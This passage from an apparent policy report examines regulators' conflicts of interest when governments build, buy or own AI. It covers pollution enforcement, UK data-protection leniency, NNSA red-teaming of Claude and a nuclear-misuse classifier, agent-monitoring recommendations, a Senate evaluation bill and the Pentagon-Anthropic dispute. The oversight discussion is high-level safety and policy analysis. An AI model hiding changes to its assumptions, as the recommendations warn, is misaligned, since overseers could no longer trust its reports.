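| Fine for an air violation | −5 percentage points | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | −3 percentage points | 3% less likely | No |

Only about 5 per cent of the power plants and hospitals were high-priority violators in a given year, so a 20 per cent increase means one extra violator per 100 facilities. The extra health violations amount to one more per utility every fifty years. The gap in monitoring violations, such as late or missing water tests, is larger and probably better evidence about management, because a missed test is usually the management's fault, while polluted source water can cause a health violation under any owner.

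The figures for penalties mix two kinds of percentage. The 20 per cent for air fines is relative. Together with the five-point gap, it implies that regulators fined private facilities in about 25 of every 100 enforcement actions and public ones in about 20. The 3 per cent for water is a difference in percentage points. The model's coefficient implies a fall from about 15 formal actions per 100 violating utilities to about 12, which is also about a fifth in relative terms. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18 per cent of the time. Konisky and Teodoro reply that their data cover almost every utility of this size, so the gap really existed in those years. That is a fair description of the data, but it doesn't show that public ownership caused the gap.

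There is fairly good evidence that public bodies break the rules more often, but the evidence that regulators punish them less rests mainly on one result, about fines for air violations. Regulators were about as likely to take some action against a public plant as against a private one, but less likely to add a fine. The statistical models account for the facility's record but not for how serious the current violation was, so milder violations at public plants could explain part of the gap.

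Researchers disagree somewhat even about whether public bodies commit more violations. In an earlier study of water systems, Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that the study's detailed results broadly agree with their own. When Konisky and Teodoro widened their air sample to every type of large facility, public bodies still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

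### State-owned firms in China

In China the regulator and the polluter often belong to the same local government. Wang, Mamingi and colleagues (2003), in *Incomplete Enforcement of Pollution Regulation*, studied water pollution charges in Zhenjiang, an industrial city, between 1993 and 1997. A national formula set what each factory owed, but the city's environmental bureau lacked the power to collect it all and had to bargain. The share of its charge that each factory paid is therefore an unusually direct measure of leniency. State-owned firms bargained their charges down further than private firms did. Firms in financial trouble also got larger reductions, and firms that had drawn public complaints got smaller ones.

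*Political Connections and Industrial Pollution* finds that Chinese firms with state ownership pay lower environmental levies, though the reductions are smaller in more developed provinces. Eaton and Kostka (2017) describe "central protectionism", in which the national government shields its biggest companies from environmental rules, but they also see growing resolve among regulators. According to Jingjing Wang, the environment ministry publicly named 19 large companies in 2013 that were penalised for repeatedly faking their sulphur figures, including the country's five major electricity companies and its largest state-owned coal producer.

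However, *State ownership and cost‐effectiveness of environmental policies* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that state-owned firms in China cut their emissions more than private firms did when the government ordered reductions. The state-owned firms mostly invested in cleaner equipment, while the private firms mostly cut production. This is compatible with lenient charging, because a government can order its own companies to cut emissions and still charge them less than they owe.

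The Chinese study closest to AI, *State Ownership and Corporate Compliance* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tracked security flaws in more than 6,000 popular mobile apps, month by month, before and after China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law. Because it measured the flaws directly, its results don't depend on which companies the authorities chose to investigate. Companies with substantial state ownership improved their apps' security by about 5 to 7 per cent compared with purely private firms. Improvements at companies in which the state held only a small stake were about 2 to 3 per cent smaller than at private firms.

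Lin and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects of state ownership. Any state stake makes regulators more forgiving, but only a large one lets the state appoint managers and punish them for disobedience. A small stake therefore protects the company without giving the state much control over it. They argue that the same could happen in democracies, and cite the US government's stake in Intel as an example of the trend. Their data come only from China, where the ruling party has unusually strong control over executives, so full ownership may not bring the same benefit elsewhere. The warning about small stakes seems more likely to apply in other countries, since it requires only a regulator that hesitates to hurt the state's investment.

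### Why Congress let states fine the federal government

The law sometimes prevents a regulator from penalising a public body. The US Department of Energy owned a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, where contractors processed material for nuclear weapons and produced radioactive and other hazardous waste. In March 1986, Ohio sued the department, seeking penalties for past breaches of waste and water law. A federal appeals court held, in an opinion reproduced by Justia, that Congress had given up the government's immunity under both laws.

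The Department of Energy accepted that a court could fine it to make it obey an order, but denied that anyone could fine it for past violations. InforMEA, a database of environmental law, calls these "coercive" and "punitive" fines. The Supreme Court agreed with the department on 21 April 1992, according to ELR's *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992). A federal plant could therefore break the law until a court ordered it to stop, without owing the state a fine for the earlier violations.

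Congress responded within six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which became law on 6 October 1992. States can now sue the federal government over hazardous waste and collect fines, as EPA's *Federal Facilities Compliance Act Table* sets out. They must normally spend the money on environmental protection, according to the statute's text in PocketLaw's *Section 6961 application of federal state and local law to federal facilities*. The Act did not cover the water law that Ohio had also invoked, and it made an exception for the Energy Department's storage of mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous. The department kept its immunity over that storage for three years, and could keep it after that if it followed an approved clean-up plan.

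The Act also let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issue orders to other federal agencies, but an agency, unlike a private company, has the right to confer with the head of the EPA before an order becomes final.

### Data protection

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been openly lenient towards public bodies since 2022. In an open letter that June, it argued that fining a public body takes money from the services its victims use, so that they "get punished twice" (ICO, 2022). It said it would issue more public reprimands and keep fines for the worst cases.

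The ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024) shows how much difference this made. In twelve cases, ICO staff had proposed, or later estimated, fines totalling £23.2 million, but the public bodies paid £1.2 million. Eight of the twelve received a reprimand and no fine. One of these was the Department for Education, which had faced a £10 million fine after an outside firm used its database of learners' records for commercial purposes. The Cabinet Office's fine for publishing the addresses of people on an honours list fell from £500,000 to £50,000. The ICO might have reduced some of the proposed fines anyway after the bodies replied, but this is still better evidence than the pollution studies offer, because it compares two figures from the same regulator for the same breach.

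Comparisons with private companies are less reliable. Capita, an outsourcing company, had to pay £14 million after hackers stole data on 6.6 million people, according to Mondaq's *Capita Data Breach*. The Electoral Commission, a public body that holds voters' details, got a reprimand after a hacker gained access to data on about 44 million. But the ICO would have fined the Commission only about £1 million under its ordinary approach, so most of the difference must have causes other than leniency toward public bodies, such as the type of data and the size of the company.

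The regulator defends its policy by saying it has other ways to press public bodies. The ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025) mentions going to senior officials, select committees and Parliament. Critics reply that a reprimand is weak. Alex Lawrence-Archer, a data protection solicitor, told Computer Weekly that a reprimand creates no enforceable obligation, so the regulator would have to start a new case if nothing changed. The review found mixed effects. Some central government departments improved their procedures, but data protection officers elsewhere, including in local authorities, said the weaker threat of fines made it harder to get money and attention for compliance.

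The policy is now permanent, though still under review. ICO's *Public sector approach* (2025) reserves fines for "the most egregious cases", which may include discrimination caused by automated decisions, so a public body could still be fined over its AI system. ICO's *Police Scotland fined £66k and reprimanded following serious data mishandling* reports that in March 2026 the regulator fined the force for copying the entire contents of a complainant's phone and passing them on, and that it reduced the fine to £66,000 because the force is a public body. In September the regulator gave London's Metropolitan Police a reprimand and a binding order, but no fine, for sharing suspects' details on an unapproved platform. In October it reprimanded Staffordshire Police, according to Muncaster (2026), *ICO Reprimands Staffordshire Police After Domestic Abuse Breach*.

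The ICO found that 37 per cent of data protection authorities in countries under the EU's data protection regulation do not fine public bodies, 33 per cent impose reduced fines, and 27 per cent treat them like any other organisation. Portugal's authority, which is in the last group, fined the national statistics institute €4.3 million over the 2021 census.

This record complicates the arguments both for and against separation. Separation would not by itself produce equal treatment. The British regulator builds none of the systems it regulates and has no stake in their success, yet it gave public bodies a discount of about 95 per cent in those twelve cases. Its stated reason, the effect on public budgets, would apply just as much to an independent AI regulator. However, the regulator announced its leniency and published the figures, so outsiders could criticise it, whereas NISA, Japan's nuclear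 regulator before Fukushima, published nothing about its own leniency.

### From pollution to AI models

The American study provides little evidence about a regulator and a developer that report to the same minister. Local governments ran 302 of its 346 public power plants and 3,605 of its 3,797 public water utilities, while state agencies and the EPA regulated them. When Konisky and Teodoro separated the levels of government, their results on penalties were mixed, probably because so few of the facilities were federal or state-run.

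A minister who oversees both the regulator and the developer could make enforcement stricter or weaker. The minister could order the developer to fix a model faster than any court could, as the Chinese state seems to do with the companies it controls. But a minister who wants the model launched could settle the matter in a meeting before anyone records a violation, and the developer would then look law-abiding in enforcement statistics. I expect the second outcome to be more common when a launch date is close, but none of these studies tests this.

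Pollution is also much easier to prove than a model's dangers. A laboratory can measure whether a water sample exceeds the legal limit, and a second laboratory can check the result. A test of a model's dangers can give a borderline result, as in the invented example of the ministry's model. In the American air data, officials were lenient in deciding whether to fine, where they had plenty of discretion, but hardly at all in deciding whether to act. If leniency depends on discretion, AI regulators will have more room for it than pollution inspectors have had.

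Statistics will not settle the question for AI either. A study needs roughly 1,100 violations by public bodies and as many by private ones to detect a fall in the rate of fines from 25 to 20 per cent with reasonable confidence. No country will have that many government-built frontier models. To find out whether a regulator favours the state's models, researchers will have to compare individual decisions, including decisions to take no action, and regulators rarely publish those.

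## Does building AI make the US Department of Energy a better or a less independent evaluator?

The US Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, including those that design the country's nuclear weapons. It builds AI for science, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has tested private companies' models for nuclear dangers. If builders inside government find and act on more hazards than outsiders do, the Department's record should contain some evidence of this.

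### What the Department has built

President Trump launched the Department's main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, on 24 November 2025 with the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for a platform that links supercomputers, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories, and includes AI models trained for particular sciences.

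It also requires strict cybersecurity and vetting of the platform's users to guard against theft, but it provides for much less scrutiny of the models. The Secretary must report to the president every year on matters such as research results, partnerships and student participation, but the required topics do not include the models' safety. The order sets up no outside safety review either, although LawAI, a legal research institute, called it a timely opportunity to modernise oversight of research with dangerous uses.

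The order provided no money. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the Department announced $320 million in awards in December 2025, including $30 million for a consortium at Argonne National Laboratory that aims to build self-improving scientific models. The Department had begun taking applications for some of those awards in 2024, before the Genesis Mission existed. Lockwood believes that the Department also took the next $293 million from other offices' research budgets and relabelled it. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

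Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Department's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, and a Senate draft proposed at most about $468 million for Genesis work. Gil told FedScoop that he was making the case to Congress for more. An official seeking more funding needs successes to announce, and this pressure worries those who want to separate building AI from evaluating it.

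By October 2026 the Department had chosen 297 projects. Of the first 278, universities led 168 and the Department's own laboratories led 87, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. The larger awards pay for tools such as a simulation of a fusion device and an assistant for running particle accelerators. On the weapons side, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that its scientists developed with AI and 3D printing. They dropped it from 32,000 feet in two successful tests in May, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports.

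As far as is publicly known, the Department has not trained a frontier model from scratch. Its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, describes specialised models trained on the laboratories' simulations and experiments. It also describes agents, which are models that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves, built on American companies' frontier models.

The fact sheet also lists frontier models that the Department and NNSA have "tuned", meaning that staff trained finished models further on new data, which makes the answer less clear-cut. A tuned copy of a current frontier model would still be a frontier model, even if the Department did only the last part of the work. If the new data included weapons research, the copy could also be more dangerous than the original in that field. According to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching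 key Genesis Mission goals*, Gil told a House committee in December 2025 that some Genesis models would be classified. The public may therefore never hear of the riskiest ones.

The Department could probably train a very large model. According to slides from the Idaho National Laboratory, the Department's supercomputers have a combined speed of more than 4 × 10^21 low-precision operations a second. At a third of that speed, they would need about 21 hours to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. The real time would be far longer, because the machines are in different laboratories and have other users. Equinox, a machine with about 10,000 chips that the Department plans for Argonne, could do the work alone in roughly two to five months at the chips' usual ratings.

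Brandon Williams, who heads the Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), doesn't expect his agency to lead in AI. He said the U.S. government "can no longer set the pace" because industry invests so much more (FedScoop, *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*). Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its classified Venado supercomputer (NNSA, August 2025). So the Department knows frontier models mainly as a customer that adapts them.

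### How it tests other people's models

In April 2024, NNSA experts began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to make it fail, to find out whether people could use it to help develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic believed that this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). There, the testers could compare the model's answers with the weapons laboratories' own knowledge.

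NSM-25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum, made NNSA the government's lead tester for nuclear and radiological risk. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) lists this duty alongside an instruction to design and build large facilities that can use frontier AI for research and intelligence. The White House therefore gave the Department both roles deliberately, in the same document.

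NNSA was to develop rapid tests, working closely with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. In November 2024 the institute formed a task force of testers from several departments, including Energy and ten of its laboratories. Commerce served as the civilian point of contact for companies, while Energy contributed classified nuclear knowledge.

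The best-documented result is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations with Claude into harmless and worrying ones. It should allow a student's question about how a reactor works but flag a question about how to build a bomb. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes how NNSA developed a list of warning signs during a year of red-teaming. Anthropic then built the classifier with NNSA and the laboratories and tested it on more than 300 invented prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that NNSA checked whether the classifier had sorted them correctly.

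The nuclear safeguard that Anthropic built with the Department of Energy was right 96 per cent of the time. It caught 94.8 per cent of the questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, according to BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse*. If these figures all come from the same test, they imply that about three-quarters of the prompts concerned weapons and only about 75 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4 per cent, which would affect a great many people in a service with millions of users.

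Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that early data from real conversations suggest the classifier works well, and offers the method to other companies. The classifier is an achievement for the Department, because a company without its help would have had to guess at the warning signs.

The public knows much less about the red-teaming itself. NNSA has not published its questions, the models' scores or the score at which it would call a model dangerous. Keeping the questions secret is easy to defend, because a list of the most revealing ones would help a bomb-maker. It is harder to see how an enemy could use the number of models NNSA has tested or the number that needed changes.

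NNSA's public mandate lapsed in June 2026, when NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25. The White House text of the new memorandum calls for standard testing methods from the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, and directs the Secretary of Energy to develop national security AI through the Genesis Mission. The public text therefore expands the Department's role in building AI and reduces its role in evaluating it, although Energy still has a part in red-teaming exercises with willing companies, and the classified annex may well have renewed NNSA's testing of AI models for nuclear risks.

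Another order that June set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models cross the threshold (Federal Register, 2026). JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* names four departments in that part of the order, and Energy is not among them.

### Where the two roles meet

The Genesis Mission's models team both builds AI models and, according to the Department of Energy, creates the tools and benchmarks used to test each model's robustness, scientific validity and safety. It promises to make these open, so outsiders could in principle run them on any model that the Department releases, but not on a classified one.

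The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has described the same weakness elsewhere in government. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for risky cyber models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. The Genesis team has less power than the NSA's director because its tests cannot restrict anybody else's model, but it has a more direct interest in the results.

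Outside the laboratories, the Department depends on companies whose models it may have to test. Twenty-four organisations, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, signed agreements with it in December 2025. By June 2026 its partner list still included OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. The Department gave no reason on the list. The omission may be political, because Anthropic had been in open conflict with the Department of War since early 2026.

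FedScoop reports that the Genesis Mission's partners have promised $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and "tokens", the units in which companies measure and charge for a model's use. That is more than five times the Senate's proposed budget for the mission, although the comparison is rough, because the promise may cover several years and the companies may have valued their own products generously. Every team on the platform reaches frontier models through one gateway, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). If NNSA found that a partner's model was too dangerous to release, the finding could embarrass a supplier that hundreds of the Department's teams rely on.

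A conflict of this kind could help or hurt a company. A partner that has given the Department free computing power might hope for lenient treatment, while a company that has quarrelled with the White House might fear harsh treatment. Anthropic shared its models with NNSA before any other company is publicly known to have done so, but it is now the one missing from the list.

The laboratories are also under pressure to move quickly. Gil, the mission's director, told Congress that the single failure he feared was "that we don't move fast enough", according to FedScoop. He was answering fair concerns about foreign competition, and he also promised to protect what the laboratories create. But a laboratory scientist with a worrying test result would know that Gil was hoping for news that wouldn't slow the work.

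### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate bill *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would make the Department the country's main AI evaluator. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 29 September 2025, two months before the Genesis Mission began. Blumenthal wanted a federal body to be "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, jobs and civil liberties, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*.

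The bill would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in commerce would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department. They would also have to hand over the code, training data, model weights and details of the training on request.

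The bill would bar a developer that refused from releasing the system and fine it at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum.

The ban on release depends on whether the developer cooperates, not on the test result, so it is weaker than it first appears. A developer that handed over everything requested could still release its model after an alarming report. The Department's main power would be deciding what to request, since withholding a requested item would break the law.

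The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, welcomes the bill. But MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) points out that developers need not disclose anything before they train a model or use it internally. This gap is slightly narrower than it sounds, because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who is taking steps to begin a training run. The Secretary could therefore request material that early, but would first have to learn about the run.

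The Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law, and update it every year. The programme would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". A department that already builds AI and owns laboratories would be a natural candidate to run a nationalised company, so its officials would be advising Congress on whether their own department should grow. Congress would make the decision, but it would rely on secret test results that only the Department could fully interpret.

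Whether the bill covers the Department's own models depends largely on the word "person". The bill applies to "a person" who develops or deploys a system but does not define the term. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a presumption like California's to the federal government and held that a federal agency was not a person under a patent law. The Department itself would probably be exempt, but the companies that run its laboratories are persons, so the bill could apply to them. The table shows the likely results for three kinds of model.

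| Model | Above 10^26 operations? | Used in commerce? | Would the bill apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialised model for one science | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not |
| A company's frontier model, tuned for secret weapons work | Probably | No | Probably not |
| A tuned frontier model that universities and companies can use on the Genesis platform | Probably | Arguably | To the laboratory's contractor, but probably not to the Department |

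Even in the last case, the Department would be enforcing the law against a contractor that was following its instructions, and it might have to reimburse the contractor for the fine under the usual terms of government contracts. Nothing in the text suggests that the senators meant to spare the Department. Like the drafters in California, they seem to have had only companies in mind.

One clause could reduce the conflict of interest by requiring the programme to arrange independent outside assessments and "blind model evaluations", as far as feasible. Testers could hardly favour anyone if they did not know whether a model came from a partner, a rival or their own laboratory. But hiding a model's origin would be difficult because models often have a recognisable style.

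The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and it has apparently not moved since. It will expire in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

### What the double role has produced

The Department's expertise has clearly improved safety in one case, the nuclear classifier, but that expertise came from decades of weapons work. NNSA began testing Claude a year and a half before the Genesis Mission existed, and it contributed its knowledge of which questions about bombs are dangerous. The case therefore adds little to the argument that testers should also be builders.

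Building AI may also help the department judge what a hostile state could achieve with it. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published in War on the Rocks, NNSA's administrator claims that AI and 3D printing together can produce solutions at a fraction of the usual time and cost. If he is right, NNSA now has direct experience of how much AI speeds up skilled weapons engineers. But he has an interest in the project's success, and a test vehicle is much simpler than a warhead.

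The laboratories have also learned practical lessons about agents. *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation*, a set of slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, includes recommendations from a meeting of people who build Genesis agents. They recommended checking both an agent's final answer and whether it can recover from a failure without hiding changes to its assumptions. For agents that control physical equipment, they called for a kill switch and monitoring that does not depend on the agent. This is the sort of advice people learn from watching systems fail. The recommendations are not binding, and there is no public evidence that NNSA has applied these lessons in its tests of commercial models.

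However, no public evidence shows that the conflict of interest has caused harm, such as NNSA softening a finding for a partner or the Department releasing a Genesis model despite a bad test result. The evidence so far shows only an opportunity for bias, though a considerable one.

However, the lack of known cases is weak evidence of good conduct, because outsiders could not have found one. The results are secret, and a dispute is unlikely to reach a court because NNSA's tests of commercial models have relied on companies' cooperation. Published results from CAISI, a civilian tester, would have allowed some comparison, but in June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new cyber order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

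On present evidence, its nuclear weapons work makes the Department a better evaluator, and building AI has not yet visibly improved it further. It could strengthen its case with little effort by publishing each year how many models it tested, how many tests raised concerns and how many models changed before release, with separate figures for its partners' models and its own.

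## The US government as reviewer, customer and possible shareholder of AI companies

The Department of Energy's conflict of interest comes partly from building AI, but a government can also have a similar conflict if it buys AI models or owns shares in the companies that make them. In 2026 the US government reviewed companies' frontier models before release and bought those models for its own agencies. It also discussed taking shares in the companies, which would give it a financial interest in the results of its own reviews.

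### The proposals for a public stake

Sam Altman pitched a government stake to the Trump administration in 2025. Mint reported in June 2026 that senior officials had held preliminary talks about stakes in AI developers, and noted that a stake would also give the companies a "stamp of approval" from their regulators. According to Hindustan Times, the Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI was in talks to give the government a 5 per cent stake before listing its shares. OpenAI suggested that other large American AI companies do the same. The shares would probably go into a public fund, perhaps modelled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend.

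In June, Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own 50 per cent of the largest AI companies, with government representatives on their boards. Anthropic proposed a "digital dividend" that would pay Americans from taxes on AI companies, so the government would not need to own shares.

The precedent is the government's August 2025 investment of $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a 9.9 per cent stake. The stake was worth $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion after a sell-off in the autumn of 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The deal shows how much such a stake can earn, but Intel does not train frontier models, so the deal does not show how the government would treat a company whose product it might have to stop.

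When TIME asked Trump in the autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed the idea with the administration. As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have announced an agreement, and Congress has not enacted Sanders's plan.

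### What 5 per cent would be worth

At OpenAI's reported valuation of $852 billion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.6 billion. If a safety decision moved the share price by 10 per cent, the government's stake would gain or lose $4.26 billion. The table repeats this calculation for other proposals and divides the results among about 340 million US residents.

| Stake | Value | Effect of a 10% move | Per resident |
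|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $4.3 billion | $13 |
| 5% of OpenAI at the $1.4 trillion it was seeking in the autumn | $70 billion | $7 billion | $21 |
| 50% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $426 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 |
| 5% of six large companies | $800 billion | $80 billion | $235 |

The $800 billion figure comes from Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, which counts Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. A decision about one model would be unlikely to change the value of all six companies by 10 per cent, but a strict general rule might.

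A loss of $4.26 billion would barely affect the federal budget. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, or $4.26 billion every five or six hours. Its Intel stake lost nearly five times that amount in the autumn sell-off. No official would personally keep any of the gain. The sum alone would probably not sway a reviewer.

Some officials would still have reasons to care about the share price. The Commerce Department negotiates equity deals and announced four in a single week in the autumn. It also contains CAISI, which tests frontier models. If Commerce negotiated the OpenAI stake, a bad test result from CAISI could reduce the value of a deal that the commerce secretary had made. The president could take credit for a rising share price and would have to explain a fall. CAISI's staff would be aware of these interests even if nobody told them to be lenient.

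Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Mint that Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". He was worried about poor returns, but the lack of such an officer also means that no single official is responsible for keeping the government's investments separate from its regulation.

A dividend would also give voters a financial interest in the companies. Few people would notice $13, especially since a fund would pay out only part of its value each year. They would be more likely to notice payments from a fund that held shares in all six companies. With such a fund, the government would have less reason to protect any one company, because customers who left OpenAI might go to Google or Anthropic, but it would lose more from a rule that slowed the whole industry.

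### Power over releases

The government already had considerable influence over when companies released their models. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as a cyber risk. That month, OpenAI delayed the wider launch of GPT-5.6, then its latest model, at the administration's request. The administration also ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to withdraw foreigners' access to its most advanced models. It lifted that restriction after Anthropic assured the government that it had made immediate fixes, according to Hindustan Times.

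These decisions came within weeks of the reported talks about shares. There is no public evidence that anyone offered a stake in return for a gentler review, and OpenAI had to delay its launch. But a company would find it hard to refuse shares to a government that was also deciding whether to ask for another delay. Once the government held shares, it would also be tempted not to ask for a delay shortly before the company's stock market listing, since that could lower the value of its investment.

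In September the administration turned to self-regulation. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The auditors must be independent, and Trump calls the accord morally binding, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026).

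On 3 December the White House and the companies set deadlines for some of these promises. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

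The accord reduces the government's conflict of interest in one respect, because outside auditors would monitor the models instead of federal officials. But the companies choose and pay those auditors. The accord is also voluntary, so the government would have to use its other powers to make a company act on an unfavorable audit. The most obvious is its power as a customer, which the Pentagon had already used against Anthropic.

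### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Department used Claude.

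On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department of War's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare its models essential to national security and compel it to supply them without restrictions. The two threats implied opposite views of Anthropic, but either could pressure it to accept the terms.

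Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even on civilian work. The NNSA, which had tested Claude for nuclear dangers, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. If those orders covered the safety tests, the contract dispute also interrupted a check on nuclear risks.

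The Department's regulations require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence before such a designation. According to the court, the government's only written rationale was instead a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote it after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Two days later he emailed Anthropic about a new contract and said "we are very close here". Michael therefore had a structural conflict of interest, because he was both negotiating with a supplier and judging whether it was a threat.

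Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the first law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The Department remained free to choose another supplier.

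The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the second law. That law covers "any person" who may manipulate a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation even if Anthropic's motives are good. It had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but this ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

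Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, but the court had apparently not decided by late November.

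The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, since an army must know that its tools will work when it needs them. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Department could simply stop buying from the company. An ordinary customer would have done that, but Hegseth also told other companies whom they could trade with, which is closer to what a regulator does.

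Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the D.C. Circuit's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). This may be an overstatement, because the secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security. But developers train nearly all commercial frontier models to refuse some tasks, so the Pentagon could threaten other suppliers over their safety limits in the same way.

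The government's interests as a shareholder and as a customer could both weaken safety limits on AI models. If it owned shares in Anthropic, it would have a reason to treat the company gently and might overlook a dangerous model. The Pentagon, as a customer, treated Anthropic harshly and wanted to remove two limits that the company considered necessary because of how its model behaved. The Pentagon argues that the law should set such limits, not a supplier, but this is less reassuring because the same administration has so much influence over the law.

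### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal work on AI. The force is meant to keep America ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force therefore has to both promote AI and guard against its dangers.

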